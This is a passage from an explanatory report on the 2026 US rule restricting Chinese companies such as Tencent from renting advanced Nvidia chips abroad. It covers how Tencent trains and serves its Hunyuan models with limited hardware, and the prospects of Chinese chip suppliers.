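Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells come to about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and thinks it covers almost any AI data centre. But it applies to the computing power that Chinese companies get, so a large data centre could still rent them a few hundred chips, enough for modest work. At their theoretical peak, 333 B200s could train a model of 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about six and a half days. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would take them nearly two years.

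Splitting a large job among several sites won't necessarily avoid the requirement. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The requirement also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later reassigns to Chinese customers.

#### Japan, Australia and the five named countries

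The new rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden buyers. Japan and Australia are not on that list, but the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies to data centres "wherever located", so it also covers those in Osaka and Sydney.

The list now separately requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries, whoever the final customer is. Sellers are exempt if the recipient is an American company, or belongs to one, and they meet reporting requirements. Oracle, an American company, can therefore still bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but the other requirement applies if it uses them to serve Tencent above the threshold. Datasection needs no licence under either provision to receive chips in Osaka for Japanese customers.

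The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. Tencent relies on AI to choose which advertisements and videos people see, so it could presumably keep renting chips abroad for that. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre's owner may have trouble telling which job a customer is running.

#### Dates and existing contracts

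The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027 while it is in force. Press accounts differ on the effective date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly reported a 90-day delay.

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". The rule therefore doesn't immediately cancel Tencent's existing leases. The data centres' owners already have chips, but the rule threatens their supply of new ones, and few AI data centres could stay competitive for long without them.

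BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. If they hold up, an owner that relied on the older opinions could face legal trouble over deals it thought were lawful.

Tencent cancelled prepaid contracts before February. Notes on its 18 November earnings call by the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, link the cancellations to the new rule, which suggests that Tencent doubted the owners would get licences. Management said that inference was unaffected for the time being. Martin Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate", according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

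### The dispute over remote access

BIS presents the new rule as a logical extension of the earlier ones. The US government barred Tencent from owning Blackwell chips, but Tencent could still rent thousands of them, and a model trained on rented chips is just as capable. The agency argues that such models could help China with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its argument is based on what the computing power makes possible, so it does not require evidence that Tencent did military work.

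Nvidia has maintained that the export rules are designed to let cloud companies build and operate outside the restricted countries. Huang argued more broadly that chip controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and that once those developers write their software for Chinese chips, the United States loses both the revenue and its influence over the technology. Renting also keeps the hardware outside China, with an owner that can cut off a customer.

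The power to cut off access to rented chips matters more for inference than for training. If a company serves its users from rented chips, losing access stops the service, but a company that has finished training a model can copy the parameters home and keep using them even if it later loses access. Tencent wanted the Oracle chips for training first, so the power to cut it off would have mattered less with each model it completed.

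Supporters and opponents of the rental restriction can both cite Tencent's record when arguing about Chinese substitutes. Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips well before Washington restricted renting, so allowing rentals to continue would not have been enough to keep China on American technology. But Tencent spent heavily to rent Nvidia chips abroad despite that pressure, which suggests that it did not yet regard Chinese chips as adequate replacements. For supporters of the rule, that is a reason to act while the restriction still hurts, though Nvidia could answer that Tencent was a customer worth keeping.

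## How Tencent trains and runs Hunyuan with limited chips

Tencent could have enough chips to answer every question its users ask and still have too few to train the next Hunyuan model. The computing power needed for inference grows with the number of users and the amount of text they request, and Tencent can limit it by giving them a smaller model. Training takes a large block of computing power all at once, and if a company spreads the work over a year, the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

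Tencent's executives have not always made clear whether they meant chips for training models or for running them. In November 2025 the company said it had enough chips for internal use. In August 2026 Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud division, wrote in an internal magazine that a serious company-wide shortage of computing power had slowed both model training and product development, according to National Business Daily's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). The shortage may have worsened in between, or "enough" may have meant only enough to keep existing services running.

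### Mixture-of-experts models

Much of Tencent's saving in computing power comes from the design of its models. A conventional model processes every token with all its parameters, whereas a mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router selects the experts that process each token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the "active" parameters, the ones a token passes through.

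*Hunyuan-Large* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2024) describes a model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The model has 16 specialised experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the specialised experts for each token and sends the token to the one with the highest score. If an expert receives too many tokens during training, Tencent's system sends the surplus to randomly chosen experts with spare capacity instead of discarding it, as some systems do, so the model still learns from those tokens.

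Hy4, Tencent's current flagship, has 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, the same as the preview version that Tencent (2026) released in August. It is almost twice the size of Hunyuan-Large but uses slightly less arithmetic per token.

The design saves much less memory than computation. All 770 billion parameters must be in memory, where they take up 770 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H20s with 96 gigabytes each have 768 gigabytes in total, so the model would not quite fit on a standard eight-chip server without further compression. When a server handles many users at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips still read most of the parameters.

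Tencent's engineers also reduced the memory that each conversation needs. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. In Hunyuan-Large, 80 parallel units called attention heads share 8 sets of these results, and neighbouring layers share them in pairs:

8/80 × 1/2 = 1/20

The model therefore stores about 95% less than one with the standard design, which lets the same chips serve more people.

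### How long a training run takes

Hunyuan-Large learned from 7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took:

6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The Hunyuan team used a formula of its own, with N for active parameters and D for tokens:

9.59 × N × D + 2.3 × 10⁸ × D ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The result is 60% higher because the team allowed for the extra work of handling long texts and for the way the model activates its experts. The table shows how long each total would take if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical peak. These times are illustrative because Tencent does not publish the size of its training clusters. The last row uses the number of Blackwells in the Datasection contracts.

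| Chips | Usual rule | Tencent's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H800s | 6 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 H20s | 43 days | 68 days |
| 15,000 B200s | 2 days | 3 days |

A training run of six to ten weeks on H20s is slow but workable, so a company with a large stock of them could have trained a model like this one. The final run is only part of the work, though, because engineers also run experiments, restart failed runs and refine the finished model.

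Some of the experiments need little computing power. Before settling on a size, the Hunyuan team trained a series of small models, with up to 1 billion active parameters and 100 billion tokens, and extrapolated the results to larger ones. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the biggest of these small models needed less than a three-thousandth of the computing used in the final run. The results suggested that 58 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens would make the best use of the budget, and the team chose a slightly smaller model with more data.

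Newer models need more computation because they train on more text. Tencent increased the training data for Hy4 but has not given a total. If it used 30 trillion tokens, a hypothetical figure, training would require 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule. That would take 10,000 H800s about 26 days and 10,000 H20s nearly six months.

### Angel and Xingmai

Tencent's training software, Angel, deals with a shortage of memory on the chips. Training takes far more memory than inference because the system has to store each parameter and the information needed to adjust it. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

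*Angel-PTM* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tencent's system divides this data into small pages and moves them between the chips, the server's ordinary memory and its solid-state drives. The system coordinates these transfers with the calculations, so the chips spend less time waiting. Compared with existing systems in 2023, it processed training data up to 88.9% faster and handled models up to 114.8% larger in the team's tests.

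Xingmai is the network that connects Tencent's AI servers. Mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on such networks because the expert that the router picks for a token is often on another chip. In July 2024, Tencent said a new version of Xingmai had made communication 60% more efficient and large language model training 20% more efficient. The two figures are consistent if communication previously took up about 44% of training time.

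These gains help but don't close the gap between the chips. Even if the best Angel result and the full Xingmai gain multiplied together, training would be about 2.3 times as fast, while an H800 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20. American competitors can also use similar software on better chips.

More recently, Tencent used Hy4 preview to find and fix bottlenecks in the system that runs the model. Tencent says this raised throughput by 31.8%, which for inference is like having almost a third more chips.

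### The 2026 models

In December 2025 Tencent set up new departments for AI infrastructure and data and put its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, in charge of rebuilding the way it trains models, according to Kim Hyun-min's *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개* (2026). 卫夕指北 lists four subsequent releases, about two months apart on average: Hy3 preview in late April, Hy3 in July, Hy4 preview on 28 August and Hy4 on 4 November.

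Tencent trained large models from scratch less often than that pace suggests. Hy4 and its preview are the same size, so Tencent may have produced the final version largely by training the preview further. In August, Martin Lau said Tencent was training a version of Hy4 with more parameters for release later in the year, according to Huang Wanyin (2026), in *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局*. Since the November model was no larger than the preview, Lau may have meant more parameters than Hy3, or the larger version may still be to come.

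The Hunyuan team wants its next model to be much bigger and is investing heavily in reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the system adjusts it based on how well it did. Generating these attempts is inference, a task that suits the H20. More reinforcement learning therefore makes Tencent's older chips more useful for training than the table above suggests, though a bigger model still needs a long first stage of ordinary training.

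### Who gets the chips

In February 2025, Tencent added R1, a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, to its chatbot Yuanbao and began testing it in the search function of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. Tencent said Yuanbao's daily users rose more than twentyfold between February and March. R1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so each question takes more computing than with an ordinary chatbot.

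DeepSeek had already trained R1 and published its parameters, so Tencent got a strong model without training one itself. But Tencent had to supply the chips to run it. The rush of H20 orders came in the same months, and the H20 was well suited to running R1.

Lau told analysts in May 2025 that, with chips scarce, Tencent was giving priority to uses with an immediate return, such as advertising and content recommendations, and then to training Hunyuan. Better ad targeting increases Tencent's revenue almost at once, while renting out a chip brings in only the rent and may help the customer build a competing product. According to Omdia research reported in TechIntelPro's *Omdia* (2025), Tencent and other large Chinese cloud companies kept their Nvidia chips mainly for their own models. Tencent has invested in AI startups such as MiniMax and Moonshot. Its cloud business has supplied computing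 power to some of the companies it backs, including MiniMax, so a shortage there can affect them too.

A year later, Tencent was still putting its own work first, even though renting out capacity had become very profitable. In August 2026 it told analysts that it could make a profit of more than 30% by reselling computing orders it had prepaid a few months earlier. It chose to keep the capacity, hoping to earn more by training larger Hunyuan models and, after that, running the models behind WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work. Lau described renting out capacity as protection in case these plans failed.

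Tencent relaxed this policy in the third quarter, when cloud growth rose from 21% to 35%. Revenue from GPU rental rose more than 30% in a single quarter, and revenue from selling access to models more than tripled, according to 卫夕指北. WorkBuddy's revenue also grew more than fivefold, so the faster growth came partly from Tencent's own product. Newly bought equipment helped, as did more efficient inference. For example, Hy4 flash, a smaller model, costs 95% less to use than Hy4.

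Tencent takes the same economical approach with Xiaowei, an AI assistant that has 30 million daily users inside Weixin. Lau said it was deliberately less capable than Meta's assistant, Muse. Xiaowei runs on a small model, so Tencent expects that offering it to all 1.4 billion Weixin users would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in 2026.

### Zixiao, Enflame and Huawei

In September 2025, Tencent Cloud president Qiu Yuepeng said the company had "fully adapted to mainstream domestic chips". Cao notes in *Tech war* that Tencent named no brands. The phrase means that Tencent's software works on the chips, but it doesn't show how many the company uses.

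Tencent designed its own chip, Zixiao, which it announced in 2021. Zixiao is an inference chip for tasks such as live captions in Tencent's video-meeting app, and it cannot replace the chips that train large models.

Enflame, a chip designer in Shanghai, is a more serious alternative. Tencent owned about 20% of the company and accounted for more than 70% of its sales in the first nine months of 2025, according to Enflame's listing prospectus. Those sales came to roughly 400 million yuan, equal to less than 1% of Tencent's capital expenditure of 59.6 billion yuan in the same months, so Tencent relied little on Enflame.

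Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026. In the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, one unnamed person expected it to remain so in 2027, and two others said Tencent might also buy more from Enflame. The shift Tencent was considering, up to half its 2027 Nvidia budget, could be worth almost 40 times its purchases from Enflame in those nine months.

Chinese suppliers would struggle to fill orders of that size. US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, several years behind Taiwan's TSMC. Memory is also short. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million of the main silicon pieces for its AI chips in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough fast memory. In November 2026, TSMC suspended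 some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the US government closed a route that had let some of them use TSMC's factories without individual licences.

### Are Chinese chips enough?

On the earnings call that month, James Mitchell said Tencent could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, Ganglani reports. Lau agreed that domestic supply should cover inference, particularly for smaller models, but said the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

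The two statements are compatible. A training run links thousands of chips, and one chip that fails or falls behind can hold up all the others. Inference can run on many small groups of chips that work independently, so Tencent can mix suppliers and a fault affects only some users.

Still, the amount of inference is enormous. WorkBuddy alone processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent. If every one of them required a full calculation by Hy4, the arithmetic would come to:

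2 × 49 billion × 100 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations a day

By the usual rule, that is more than four times the computation of the whole Hunyuan-Large training run every day, and it would occupy about 1.9 million H20s running at 40% of their peak. Tencent's actual needs are much lower. An AI assistant sends the same documents and instructions to the model again at each step of a task, and the system can reuse its earlier calculations for them. Tencent's prices for Hy4 preview reflected this reuse, with repeated text charged at about a twentieth of the normal rate. If nine tokens in ten were repeats, Tencent would need about 190,000 chips instead of 1.9 million, and smaller models would reduce the number further. Mitchell's claim is therefore believable for a model like Hy4 flash, which Zheng reports runs efficiently on Chinese chips, but less so for a service that runs Hy4 or a larger model for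 everyone.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further than Tencent and said Alibaba's own chips could already support training very large models. If so, the main obstacle is the number of Chinese chips rather than their quality. But Wu did not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028, and he thought it was too early to know how the US rules would affect Alibaba's models.

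It will be hard to tell how much US export controls delay Tencent's next model, because the company wants that model to be much bigger, which would lengthen training even with a steady supply of chips.

### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Lau predicted that the controls would "speed up" the development of Chinese chips, and that all Chinese AI companies would eventually have to rely on them. However, in an analysis published after Washington announced the H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and projected that the gap would grow to seventeen times by late 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its new chips for 2026 would be less powerful than the best one it already sold.

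Lau and McGuire are partly talking about different things, because an industry can grow quickly and still fall further behind. In McGuire's middle scenario, Huawei's output rises from 400,000 chips in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, while its share of computing power relative to Nvidia's falls from just under 3% to 1%. A fivefold increase would be a great success for Huawei. But McGuire also says that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018:

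4.2 × 4.2 ≈ 18 times in two years

At that rate, a company that relied on Huawei would find it harder each year to train a competitive model, even as it received more chips.

McGuire's figures are forecasts used to argue for keeping the controls. They can't show how fast the Chinese industry would have grown without the controls. Lau's prediction was about the long run, which may extend well beyond 2027.

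The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers such as Tencent, which would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but also cut the chipmakers off from foreign factories, equipment and memory. Lau's prediction depends on the extra orders paying for factories and memory that China does not yet have. Until those exist, much of the money that Tencent moves away from Nvidia could go toward higher prices, and Tencent could wait longer for its chips.
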